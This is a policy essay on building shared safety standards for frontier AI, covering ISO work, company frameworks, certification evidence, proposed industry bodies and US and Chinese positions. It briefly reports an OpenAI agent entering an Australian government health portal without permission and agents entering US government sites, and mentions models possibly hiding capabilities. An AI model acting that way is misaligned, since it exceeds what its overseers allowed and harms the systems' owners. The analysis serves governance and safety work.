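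The closest thing to a frontier project is a newer, preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, described on Z/Yen's podcast page *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (May 2026). The item's editor, James Gealy of the French non-profit SaferAI, also edits 42119-8, which should make it easier to keep the two consistent. But a preliminary item doesn't commit SC 42 to anything, and it lapses if nobody turns it into a formal proposal in time.

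A more specific project has started in the United States, where ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people in June to help write INCITS 594202x, a framework for managing the unique risks of frontier AI across the whole risk-management cycle. INCITS is an American standards developer whose AI committee also prepares the US position in SC 42. If INCITS finishes first, its text could become the precursor for an international standard, as BS 5750 did for quality. ANSI didn't promise this in its announcement, and other countries may not want to start from an American draft.

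### How developers' frameworks differ from ISO's risk standards

Adding frontier requirements to an ISO standard only makes sense if frontier safety frameworks and ISO standards are compatible. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an Oxford-led memo from October 2025, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues compared the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO's risk-management standards. They used ISO 31000, the general standard on risk, and ISO/IEC 23894, which OECD describes as AI guidance to be read alongside it. They also drew on a guide to safety in standards and the risk standard for medical devices. They left out ISO/IEC 42001 because risk management is only one part of a management system, so their findings apply to 42001 indirectly.

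They went through the risk-management process in order, and the two sets of documents turned out to have different strengths.

| Stage | What ISO's risk standards add | What the developers' frameworks add |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Top management is accountable, a separate body oversees it, and both have enough resources | Channels for reporting incidents, and testing by outsiders |
| Criteria | Reasons for each criterion, and a link to how likely and how severe the harm is | Specific capability thresholds |
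| Identification | A broad search for risks, including gaps in knowledge | A short list of catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| Analysis | Several methods, combined into an estimate of risk | Tests of the model, with early signs that trigger deeper tests |
| Evaluation | A fresh judgment before and after safeguards | Direct consequences, such as not releasing the model |
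| Treatment | A justified plan and a check on the remaining risk | Safeguards specific to AI, such as misuse filters and staged release |

The difference in criteria matters most for a shared standard. Aviation regulators accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A frontier framework instead describes a capability that a model must not have without extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers rarely explained why they chose a threshold or how it related to the probability and severity of harm. It is therefore unclear whether one company's cyber and biology thresholds represent similar levels of risk, let alone whether two companies' thresholds do.

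Developers can reasonably answer that a made-up probability could be worse than an honest description, because nobody has data on AI-enabled attacks comparable to the airlines' decades of flights. But a developer can explain its reasoning without a precise figure. It could state which attackers it has in mind, what they can already do and how much damage one successful attack would cause.

The comparison relies on the 2025 versions of published documents, which companies revise often. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge several times that a developer may do more internally than its framework shows. One of the better arguments for certification is that an auditor, unlike a researcher, could ask to see that work.

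In April 2026 a larger group, including several of the same researchers, published *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026). The paper says that 42001 and 23894 mainly address narrow AI. It sorts the open problems into those where scientists disagree, those where frontier practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but don't do it well.

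Poor implementation, conflicts with established risk management, and open scientific questions need different remedies. Certification suits poor implementation, because auditors can find a company that skips an agreed step. A standards committee can resolve many of the conflicts with established risk management, because they are often about words and procedures. For example, ISO's risk standards use "risk evaluation" for comparing a risk with the criteria, while AI developers use "evaluation" for testing a model. But SC 42 can't settle a scientific question by voting. If researchers don't know how to tell whether a model is hiding a capability, a clause requiring developers to find out will produce little more than paperwork.

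Even the first step of risk management is harder with frontier AI, because ISO's approach begins with a system's intended use and a general-purpose model has no single use. *Open Problems* argues that developers must therefore also consider foreseeable misuse. It adds that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. A frontier standard could at least require developers to list them.

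### A model that crosses a cyber threshold

Suppose a developer with an ISO 42001 certificate plans to release a model in three weeks. Its own framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can break into well-defended networks without human help. In a late test, the model does this. The sales team has already promised the model to customers, and a rival is about to release a similar one.

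| Point in the process | What 42001 requires | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risk | Whether cyberattacks are on the list, and where the line is |
| Testing | Documented tests and criteria for using them | Which tests to run, how hard to try, and whether to test before internal use |
| Getting the result | A new risk assessment after a significant change, and treatment of the risk | Whether the release has to wait |
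| Accepting the remaining risk | Approval by designated management | Who that is, which could be the executive who wants the release |
| Releasing | A deployment plan and a check that the company's requirements are met | What those requirements are |
| Telling others | A plan for informing users about incidents | Whether a dangerous capability counts as an incident, and whether any government hears of it |

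A careful developer could manage the situation well under these rules. It would delay the model, restrict the hacking abilities to vetted security firms, test again and record its reasons. But another developer could decide that the threshold had been too cautious, raise it, document the change and release the model on schedule. An auditor might find nothing wrong if that developer followed its own procedure for changing criteria, and both developers would keep their certificates.

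An added clause could close much of this gap without setting a common threshold, which ISO's rules don't allow in a management-system standard. It might say that a developer shall:

- decide before testing which cyber capabilities would require extra safeguards, and justify this by the likelihood and severity of the harm;
- test for those capabilities before release and before wide internal use, giving the model the tools a skilled attacker would have;
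- hold the model back if it reaches the threshold, or if the tests can't show that it falls short;
- test again with the safeguards in place, and have someone independent of the product team accept the remaining risk in writing;
- get outside experts to review the decision;
- apply the old threshold to the model in question if it changes its policy after seeing the results.

Most of this follows the recommendations in the Oxford-led memo: justified thresholds, evaluation before and after safeguards, options decided in advance and clear triggers for bringing in outsiders. The clause's last item goes further than the memo, but the clause would be weak without it, because a threshold that a company can move after failing a test doesn't limit much. Companies would still need a way to correct a real mistake, perhaps with the outside experts' agreement.

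The clause would probably work better in a separate document than in 42001. Most organisations that use 42001 will never train a frontier model, and they would object to requirements written for the few that do. ISO and IEC took this approach in 2019 with ISO/IEC 27701, which added privacy requirements to the information security standard for organisations that wanted them. A frontier supplement could work similarly, with 42001 as the base and a second audit for the extra clauses.

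Supporters of SC 42 could then combine the parts. The supplement would specify what a developer must do, and a later version of 42119-8 or a related document would specify how to test. ISO/IEC 42006 already allows for use within wider schemes that certify AI products or services, so a scheme could require both a sound management system and a test result. Governments that wanted a common threshold could write it into the scheme or into law. This is the most convincing version of the case for SC 42, though it depends on several documents that don't exist yet.

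### Do certified companies behave differently?

Critics may reply that management-system standards reward whoever writes the best documents, since auditors rely heavily on records and customers often ask only for the certificate. The failure of c:cure, Britain's more demanding information security certificate, is some evidence for this.

The best evidence against this criticism comes from workplace safety. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certifiers' confidential records of OHSAS 18001 certificates with injury data on individual workplaces from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They wanted to separate two explanations for a good safety record at certified sites: safer workplaces might be more likely to seek certificates (a selection effect), or certification might make workplaces safer (a treatment effect).

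In the study, workplaces that earned certificates were already safer than others, and their injuries and illnesses then fell by about 20% compared with similar workplaces that had no certificate. This is a large effect for a standard that sets no limit on injuries. The study wasn't an experiment, however, so something else, such as a new manager who cared about safety, could have led to both the certificate and the improvement. The bureau's figures also come from employers' own logs, so a company could lower its count by leaving injuries out.

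Results for other standards are weaker. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with companies that did not, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 in California. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 is about quality, so the small effect on injuries isn't very surprising. It suggests that a management system mostly improves what it was written to manage, which weakens the hope that a general AI certificate will reduce catastrophic risk as a side effect.

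There is also evidence for the paperwork criticism. In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, Boiral (2007) studied how employees at nine certified organisations in Canada used the environmental standard in their daily work. He found a good deal of ceremonial behaviour, where people produced documents and prepared for audits to look compliant, while the system had little connection to the rest of their work. Nine cases are too few to show how common this is, but they do show that it can happen in organisations that pass their audits. This is compatible with Prakash and Potoski's finding that ISO 14001 members pollute less on average, because some members may improve a lot while others improve only their documentation.

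Certifiers have issued tens of thousands of certificates for workplace safety standards, but Eastern Research Group, in its review for the US Department of Labor, concluded that evidence on the standards' effects is sparse. Certifiers hold much of the data needed for better studies and have little commercial reason to share it. A shared frontier standard could avoid this problem by requiring certifiers to give researchers access to anonymised results from the start.

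Certification probably changes how some companies work, especially when the standard concerns a specific harm they can count, so the objection that it is all paperwork is too strong. But any estimate of the size of the benefit for frontier AI safety is a guess.

### How much injury data can tell us about AI disasters

The main difficulty is that AI catastrophes, unlike injuries, have so far been uncommon. In a simple comparison between two groups of equal size, a researcher would need about 640 events in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction at the usual level of statistical significance. About 20 factories with 30 injuries each per year would produce that many in one year.

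Suppose an uncertified frontier developer causes a catastrophe once in 100 years on average, and certification cuts that rate by a fifth. With ten developers in each group, the same study would take about 3,500 years. A clean record would also be weak evidence that certification works, because five certified developers would have a 61% chance of getting through a decade without a catastrophe even if certification had no effect.

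Injuries and disasters can also have different causes. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. A panel led by the former US Secretary of State James Baker later found that BP had taken its improving personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were controlling the risk of fires and explosions, when they were not. Preventing falls and burns requires different work from preventing a refinery explosion, so a company can do one well and the other badly. An AI developer could likewise reduce everyday failures, such as offensive answers or leaked customer data, and learn little about whether its next model can run a cyberattack. Unlike a company installing guard rails, a frontier AI developer also has to deal with people who deliberately look for ways around its safeguards.

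The more modest finding that an audited management system can change how people in a company behave does carry over. Researchers could test this for frontier AI by tracking events that are more common than disasters. They could check how often a developer released the same version it had tested, how often outside testers got past its safeguards, and how long a dangerous result took to reach someone who could stop the release. They could compare the same developers before and after certification, although with so few companies even this would be closer to a set of case studies than a statistical test. SC 42's project on incident reports would make the comparison easier if developers recorded near misses in the same way.

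## The case for starting with the governments and companies that already agree

If SC 42 began a frontier project tomorrow, its rules would allow up to four years before a final vote, and dozens of countries would have to accept the text. Some people would rather have a smaller group write the first version and bring in everyone else later. The leading developers and the government institutes that test their models already have much of the knowledge needed to write it, and they could revise it every few months. They could also agree on a common risk threshold, which ISO doesn't allow in a management-system standard. OHSAS 18001 is an encouraging precedent because a small group wrote it and companies used it for almost two decades before ISO 45001 existed.

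### Fort's three groupings

Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) makes a detailed argument for smaller groups. AI safety institutes are government bodies whose technical staff study and often test advanced models. Fort thinks they are well placed to help write standards because they combine expertise with official standing and can bring companies and researchers together. She compares three groups they could work through:

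- the original signatories of the Seoul Declaration, made at an AI summit in May 2024, who are the European Union and ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States);
- the United States and China, possibly with the other signatories;
- the full membership of SC 42, where the institutes would advise their national standards bodies.

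She rates each group on responsiveness (how quickly it can write and revise a text), legitimacy (whether a broad range of countries and people would trust the result), and technical expertise.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Management standards and tests, such as safety thresholds |
| United States and China | Medium | Medium | High | Management standards, such as incident response plans |
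| SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology, and standards that let systems work together |

Under this proposal, one of the two smaller groups should write a shared frontier standard, but Fort doesn't want either group to replace SC 42. She suggests that the Seoul group could later submit its standards to SC 42, and that other countries might copy them in the meantime because of the institutes' reputation.

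Fort's ratings are her own judgments, and her low score for SC 42's expertise looks too harsh. She compares the institutes with SC 42's members, which are general standards organisations, but those members send outside experts to draft the standards. OpenAI is among the companies that take part. Her low score for speed is easier to defend, since ISO/IEC 42001 took just over four years.

The group with China is the hardest to assemble. Fort notes that China may not want to join a forum made up mostly of American allies, so she also considers talks between only the US institute and a Chinese counterpart. Those talks would leave out companies, civil society and most of the world. She expects American suspicion of China's role in standards to be the main barrier.

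### What happened to the institutes

When Fort was writing, five countries had institutes. By November 2026, ten countries besides Britain had set up similar organisations, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The British and American institutes have both dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute. It refers to its American partner, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

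The British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it depends on the goodwill of the companies and of the US government. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after a US review. In a letter published in September, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Britain's AI minister has since announced that the institute is testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

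This is a bigger problem for Fort's plan than the name changes, because a group that writes common tests needs its members to be able to run them. She expected the Seoul signatories to move quickly because they are like-minded, but two of the closest allies among them seem to have disagreed about who could examine a model.

The institutes also have an international network, which governments agreed to launch at the Seoul summit, but some of their cooperation happens through agreements between two countries. On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed one that dates from 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises that the two countries will work on interoperable security standards and look for areas where they could cooperate on common international ones. This is far less than the joint drafting Fort had in mind, but it's a plausible way to begin.

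### The UK institute's best-practice plan

Fort singled out the British institute as the one where a wider mandate would matter most. On 12 October it moved partway towards the role she proposed. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the practices it considers most urgent and offers to develop them with companies and other technical bodies. The institute argues that capabilities have outpaced several of companies' risk management practices, and that risks now emerge during development, before release.

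The institute hopes this work could later inform formal technical standards, but it is not trying to impose requirements on developers. That probably makes companies more willing to share what they know, but it also means a company can ignore any practice it dislikes.

### Appia and the planned standards authority

OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation in June 2026. The Linux Foundation, which runs many open-source software projects, hosts it. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will write open specifications that turn international standards and established frameworks into criteria that outside assessors can use. The specifications will be modular, so an assessor could check a data centre, a model and an application separately, and the company selling the application could reuse the evidence about the other two. This should help auditors apply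 ISO's clauses, which are fairly general. But because Appia plans to start from existing standards, it may not fill the gaps in their coverage of frontier risk.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on a more ambitious project, a shared AI standards body. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) traces the project to 14 July, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokerage firms. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that work was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that the plan was to launch it by early 2027 without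 government oversight.

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* gives more details from that report. The authority would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, and define what the labs' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice. It would also set qualifications for auditors, which could ease the shortage of competent ones. The working group was still debating whether the authority should test models itself, because some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to test them thoroughly. The companies had not announced a launch by early December.

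### OpenAI's proposals for international rules

OpenAI has also proposed several versions of an international scheme. In May 2026 it supported a US-led governance body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for an international forum that could oversee the labs and protect them from commercial pressure to race. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he cited global aviation rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models. The aviation rules and the nuclear agency are based on treaties, so copying either could take longer than going through ISO.

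Finance is the better model for a small group. In 1988 the Basel Committee, then made up of central bankers and supervisors from a dozen rich countries, agreed on how much capital a bank should hold. More than 100 countries eventually adopted those rules, most of them without a seat on the committee.

By September OpenAI wanted to start with standards in the United States. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, set out the company's plan to build voluntary industry standards "with or without government support" while asking Congress for mandatory rules. He argued that the United States needs credible standards of its own to lead on international ones. Later that month the company asked Washington to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves.

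OpenAI's most specific idea came on 30 November. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) describes a post in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The first threshold would depend on whether the developer could reliably monitor what its model does.

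OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to judge where a model falls relative to a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 16 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely options for the next token (a word or part of a word).

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. Comparison is hard partly because models divide text differently. If two models assign the same probability to a passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 200, the first could have a perplexity of 16 and the second would then have one of 4, because 16 to the power of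 100 equals 4 to the power of 200. The second model would look much better even though both predicted the passage equally well.

Labs could fix this problem by measuring prediction per character on the same text. A few labs and institutes could settle that kind of detail in weeks, which is a good argument for starting small. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code.

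### Who writes, who checks and who can join

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the governments of Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" in November, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. They agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. The US and Chinese governments have not signed, nor have Google and Meta.

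| Effort | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who may join | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK best practice | The institute, with developers and others | Nobody is required to | Developers are welcome to take part | Plan published in October |
| Appia Foundation | Appia, from existing standards | Outside assessors | OpenAI is a founder; terms for others unclear | Founded; specifications to follow |
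| Standards authority | A body set up by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Outside testers and auditors, perhaps the authority too | Undecided | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |
| US-led forum | Governments, led by the United States | Undecided | China too, in the May version | Proposal |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Developers, perhaps with governments | Undecided | All leading developers | Proposal |
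| Paris call | The signatories | Independent testers, for some models | Open to new signatories | Signed in November |

None of these efforts has yet produced a text that an auditor could use to certify a frontier developer. They suggest that demand for common rules is strong. Supporters of starting with a smaller group say it would be faster, but they have yet to show this.

### Companies writing their own rules

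The planned authority is modeled on FINRA, which most American brokers that deal with the public must join and which can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules. The planned authority would have no comparable supervisor, at least initially, and its founders have not said how it would punish violators. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the labs originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

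The founders also have a commercial interest in the rules. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many people at the labs sincerely believe in the dangers, but points out that cheaper competitors threaten the labs' business. A September estimate from Mozilla put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Expensive tests would hurt a small open-weight developer more than they would hurt Google.

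李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that some people in the industry fear this kind of barrier. The authority would decide which models are capable enough to need evaluation, and the planners expect to leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round. Those developers would avoid the cost of evaluation for now, but they might later have to follow rules they had no part in writing.

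An institution with too little power over its founders could be as bad as one with too much power over their rivals. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) would make CAISI the US government's main institution for frontier safety. But the Institute for Security and Technology's line-by-line critique, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan can't block a deployment.

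Supporters have decent replies. Lehane says industry standards would complement federal law rather than replace it. The White House had also told the companies to reach a consensus before it would get involved, so self-regulation wasn't entirely their choice. Industry also has a lot of influence in ISO committees. A good test of the authority's first text will be whether it would have forced any of the three founders to delay a model they released. If it wouldn't have, critics can fairly say the text describes what the companies already do.

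### How many developers have to join

OpenAI's main argument for common standards is that they let a developer be careful without losing ground to its rivals. This works only if enough rivals take part. Suppose there are five developers and a thorough safety test delays each release by two months. A developer that tests loses 2% of its sales to each rival that doesn't. Testing also brings it a benefit worth 3% of sales, perhaps from fewer lawsuits and more trust.

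| Developers that test | Result for each that tests | Result for each that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −5% | +2% |
| 2 | −3% | +4% |
| 3 | −1% | +6% |
| 4 | +1% | +8% |
| 5 | +3% | – |

With these invented numbers, three developers that agree to test end up worse off than if nobody tested, but four end up slightly better off. An authority founded by three companies might therefore need one more large member before it made commercial sense for them.

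Getting a fourth member doesn't make the agreement stable, because a developer still gains 5% of sales if it stops testing. If all five test and one stops, its result rises from +3% to +8%. If four test and one stops, its result rises from +1% to +6%. The group therefore needs a law or a penalty worth more than 5% of sales, and admitting more members won't make up for a penalty that is too weak. The gain from stopping would be smaller if testing brought a larger benefit, for example if governments bought only from developers that passed. Real developers also care about things besides sales, and some would test anyway.

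### The antitrust problem

A promise among competitors to delay their products can look a lot like a cartel. US antitrust law allows rivals to write standards together but doesn't protect them if they use the process to shut others out. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. A manufacturer of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give the steel group immunity for rigging the vote, though the group's safety concerns may have been partly sincere.

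A 2004 law reduces the legal risk for standards organisations that are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. It doesn't protect the participating companies in the same way, and an authority run by three competitors might not qualify.

The companies could ask for an exemption from competition law, but a competition authority would have good reason to be suspicious. Staff who are allowed to discuss release dates for safety reasons will also learn when their rivals plan to launch, and an exemption is hard to withdraw once companies have organised themselves around it. OpenAI's shared limits raise more competition concerns than ordinary test standards because they would govern when each developer may build a more capable model. If society wants such limits, a government can impose them with much less legal risk than the companies can.

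Most of a management-system standard doesn't need an exemption. It can specify what a developer must test and who must approve the result, and leave each company to choose its own release date and price. Publishing drafts, admitting any developer that meets stated conditions and giving outsiders some of the votes would also make it harder to exclude a competitor unfairly.

### Leaving out China and smaller states

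A standard that only American allies write won't cover a Chinese model that people can download anywhere. It might encourage some customers to choose models from developers outside the group. Fort expected China to see the Seoul group's standards as illegitimate. OpenAI's May proposal, which included China, suggests that some supporters of an American-led body see the problem too.

The usual argument for starting without China is that waiting for it to join would take a long time. The Basel Committee didn't admit China until 2009, 35 years after the committee was founded, yet it still produced rules that much of the world used. But banks had a strong reason to follow those rules because foreign regulators could restrict banks that didn't, whereas the owner of a free, downloadable model doesn't need those regulators' permission.

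Smaller countries have different concerns. Eswatini's standards authority opened an AI safety centre in October that plans to draw on ISO/IEC 42001, as allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* reports. Its partners want African countries to depend less on foreign institutions to assess AI, and they propose a laboratory that takes account of African languages and conditions. The issue is technical as well as political, because a small group that tests its safeguards mostly in English and French may not notice that they fail in siSwati. Inviting a few such laboratories to run the draft tests would cost little and would improve the standard.

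### Taking the text to ISO

A small group has no vote in ISO, so a national standards body would normally have to propose its text. BSI or ANSI could offer it to SC 42 as the first working draft, as BSI did with its quality standard. SC 42's parent committee also lets approved outside organisations submit finished specifications directly to a vote of national bodies. The Linux Foundation has used this route for open-source software standards, including one on licence compliance that became ISO/IEC 5230 in 2020. Appia might be able to do the same, although a management-system standard would probably still need extra approval from ISO first.

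The group would have to leave any common risk threshold out of the ISO version. Its members could keep the threshold in their own laws or contracts while the ISO version covered the process, much as Europe kept its stricter environmental rules in EMAS. Using ISO's clause order and definitions from the start would save a lot of rewriting.

Getting the votes would be harder. The Seoul signatories could supply at most ten of SC 42's 49 P-members, since the EU isn't a national body. If all 49 voted, the group would need 23 more votes to start a project. If those 49 were the only voters on the final draft, 13 votes against would defeat it, so the group would need 27 more votes in favor. The 21 countries that called for international oversight of frontier AI in September couldn't pass a draft by themselves either, even if they were all P-members.

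Presenting a finished text can also irritate the countries whose votes are required to approve it, as happened with Britain's information security standard in 2000. A frontier text from three American companies would attract even more suspicion, especially if the companies treated changes as a threat to certificates they had already earned. They could reduce that risk by inviting other national bodies to comment from the first draft, and by promising to adopt whatever version ISO approves. The second promise might require the companies to meet stricter requirements than the ones they wrote.

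## The case that national positions will prevent a shared standard

Sceptics argue that neither SC 42 nor a small group can produce a shared frontier standard, because governments disagree about questions that a committee of experts has no power to settle. Inviting other countries to comment on a draft helps only if their governments want something similar from AI developers, and sceptics doubt that they do.

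Governments disagree about whether the risk is serious. In September President Trump dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax" at the UN General Assembly, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The same month, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health portal without permission, and by November his government had decided to regulate frontier developers by law. OpenAI's agents had also entered American government websites, so the two governments reached very different conclusions from similar evidence.

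Governments also disagree about who should set limits. The White House leaves this mostly to developers, the EU and Australia want legal duties, and Chinese regulators decide which AI services may open to the public.

The hardest disagreement is probably over what foreigners may see. A thorough evaluation of a model's hacking ability also describes what the model can attack, so a government may want to keep it secret. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads US relations with China, said in November that the United States "must stay ahead" and called Chinese models "dangerous". A government that thinks this way won't readily let Chinese auditors read an American developer's test records or trust a certificate those auditors issue.

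These disagreements make each other worse. A government that considers the danger exaggerated may see an expensive safety standard as an attempt to slow its companies down. Others will struggle to change its mind if the most persuasive evidence is secret. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, may already be close to the most the relationship allows (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

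National standards bodies, some of them independent of their governments, vote in ISO. None has yet voted on a management-system standard for frontier AI, so the positions below are those of governments unless stated otherwise.

### The United States

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a single page and entirely voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the four layers of oversight that each company promised:

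- internal controls to monitor models in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to stop them from hacking into systems;
- an internal team to check that the controls work and to fix problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee all of this.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord's signatories did not choose a common auditor or test method. They promised to meet regularly to establish standards, and agreed only that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's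 preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Trump's own statements have varied widely, which makes it hard to treat the American position as fixed. After meeting Xi in November, he told Fox News that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at the same summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but added that "we have to watch it". A voluntary ISO standard isn't regulation, but it could start to look like globalist regulation if the EU or Australia wrote it into law and American developers had to comply.

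The federal government does test models. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release, and in July *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) described work on federal standards, timelines and procedures for cyber tests. CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, has been renamed but keeps "Standards" in its name. Trump has also set up an interagency Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days from early October, until around the beginning of February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

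Congress has not passed a frontier safety law. The pending FRONTIER Act would require internal risk management and independent third-party evaluation, much like the accord but with legal force. The White House (2026) has its own national policy framework for AI, which was still a proposal in July.

The states have gone further. According to Lehane, the laws in California, New York and Illinois all require a documented safety framework with published risk assessments and reports of serious incidents, and Illinois added independent audits. California's 2025 law also requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks, so a shared standard would already have a use there. In September the state's governor ordered work on a "kill switch" for rogue models, and in October the state enacted laws to validate AI auditors.

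ANSI, which holds the American vote in ISO, is a private organization. The committee that prepares its position on AI includes companies, and the president can't simply tell it how to vote. He could make participation awkward for federal employees, because SC 42 is a subcommittee on artificial intelligence and a September executive order requires the executive branch to stop using that term wherever the law permits.

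### China

China's main official document on AI dangers is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. A national cybersecurity standards committee published it in September 2024, and a second version followed a year later. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. The second version warns about people losing control of AI and about models that spread knowledge of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It grades risk by how capable a system is, where people use it and how widely it has spread.

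China's binding rules are narrower. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The rules exempt models that a company has not offered to the public, so they don't cover a developer's most capable model while only its own staff use it.

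Much of China's work on AI standards concerns content. Its national standards for generative AI, for example, call for developers to screen training data and answers for material the state prohibits. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in official use it also covers political stability. A British delegate could read a clause requiring developers to manage "serious risks" as covering bioweapons, while a Chinese delegate could read it as also covering forbidden political speech. The committee would have to list the risks or accept that certificates from the two countries mean different things.

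The most detailed Chinese guidance on frontier risk comes from outside the ministries. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which a developer must not cross. It covers risks including cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and closely resembles the American companies' frameworks. It is not binding or government policy.

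Chinese Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, possibly to be based in Shanghai. If the Chinese government wants that organisation to set the rules for frontier AI, it may not want ISO to do so first. A similar dispute over which body should set the rules stalled an international workplace safety standard for years.

The Standardization Administration of China, which votes in ISO, is part of the government. Its vote should therefore follow official policy more closely than that of ANSI, the US member, and a deal between the two countries' presidents would probably influence the Chinese delegation more than the American one.

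### The US-China dialogue

In September, China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, during a round of trade talks in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry announced the dialogue on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's state visit that week, the two sides agreed to hold the dialogue regularly, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

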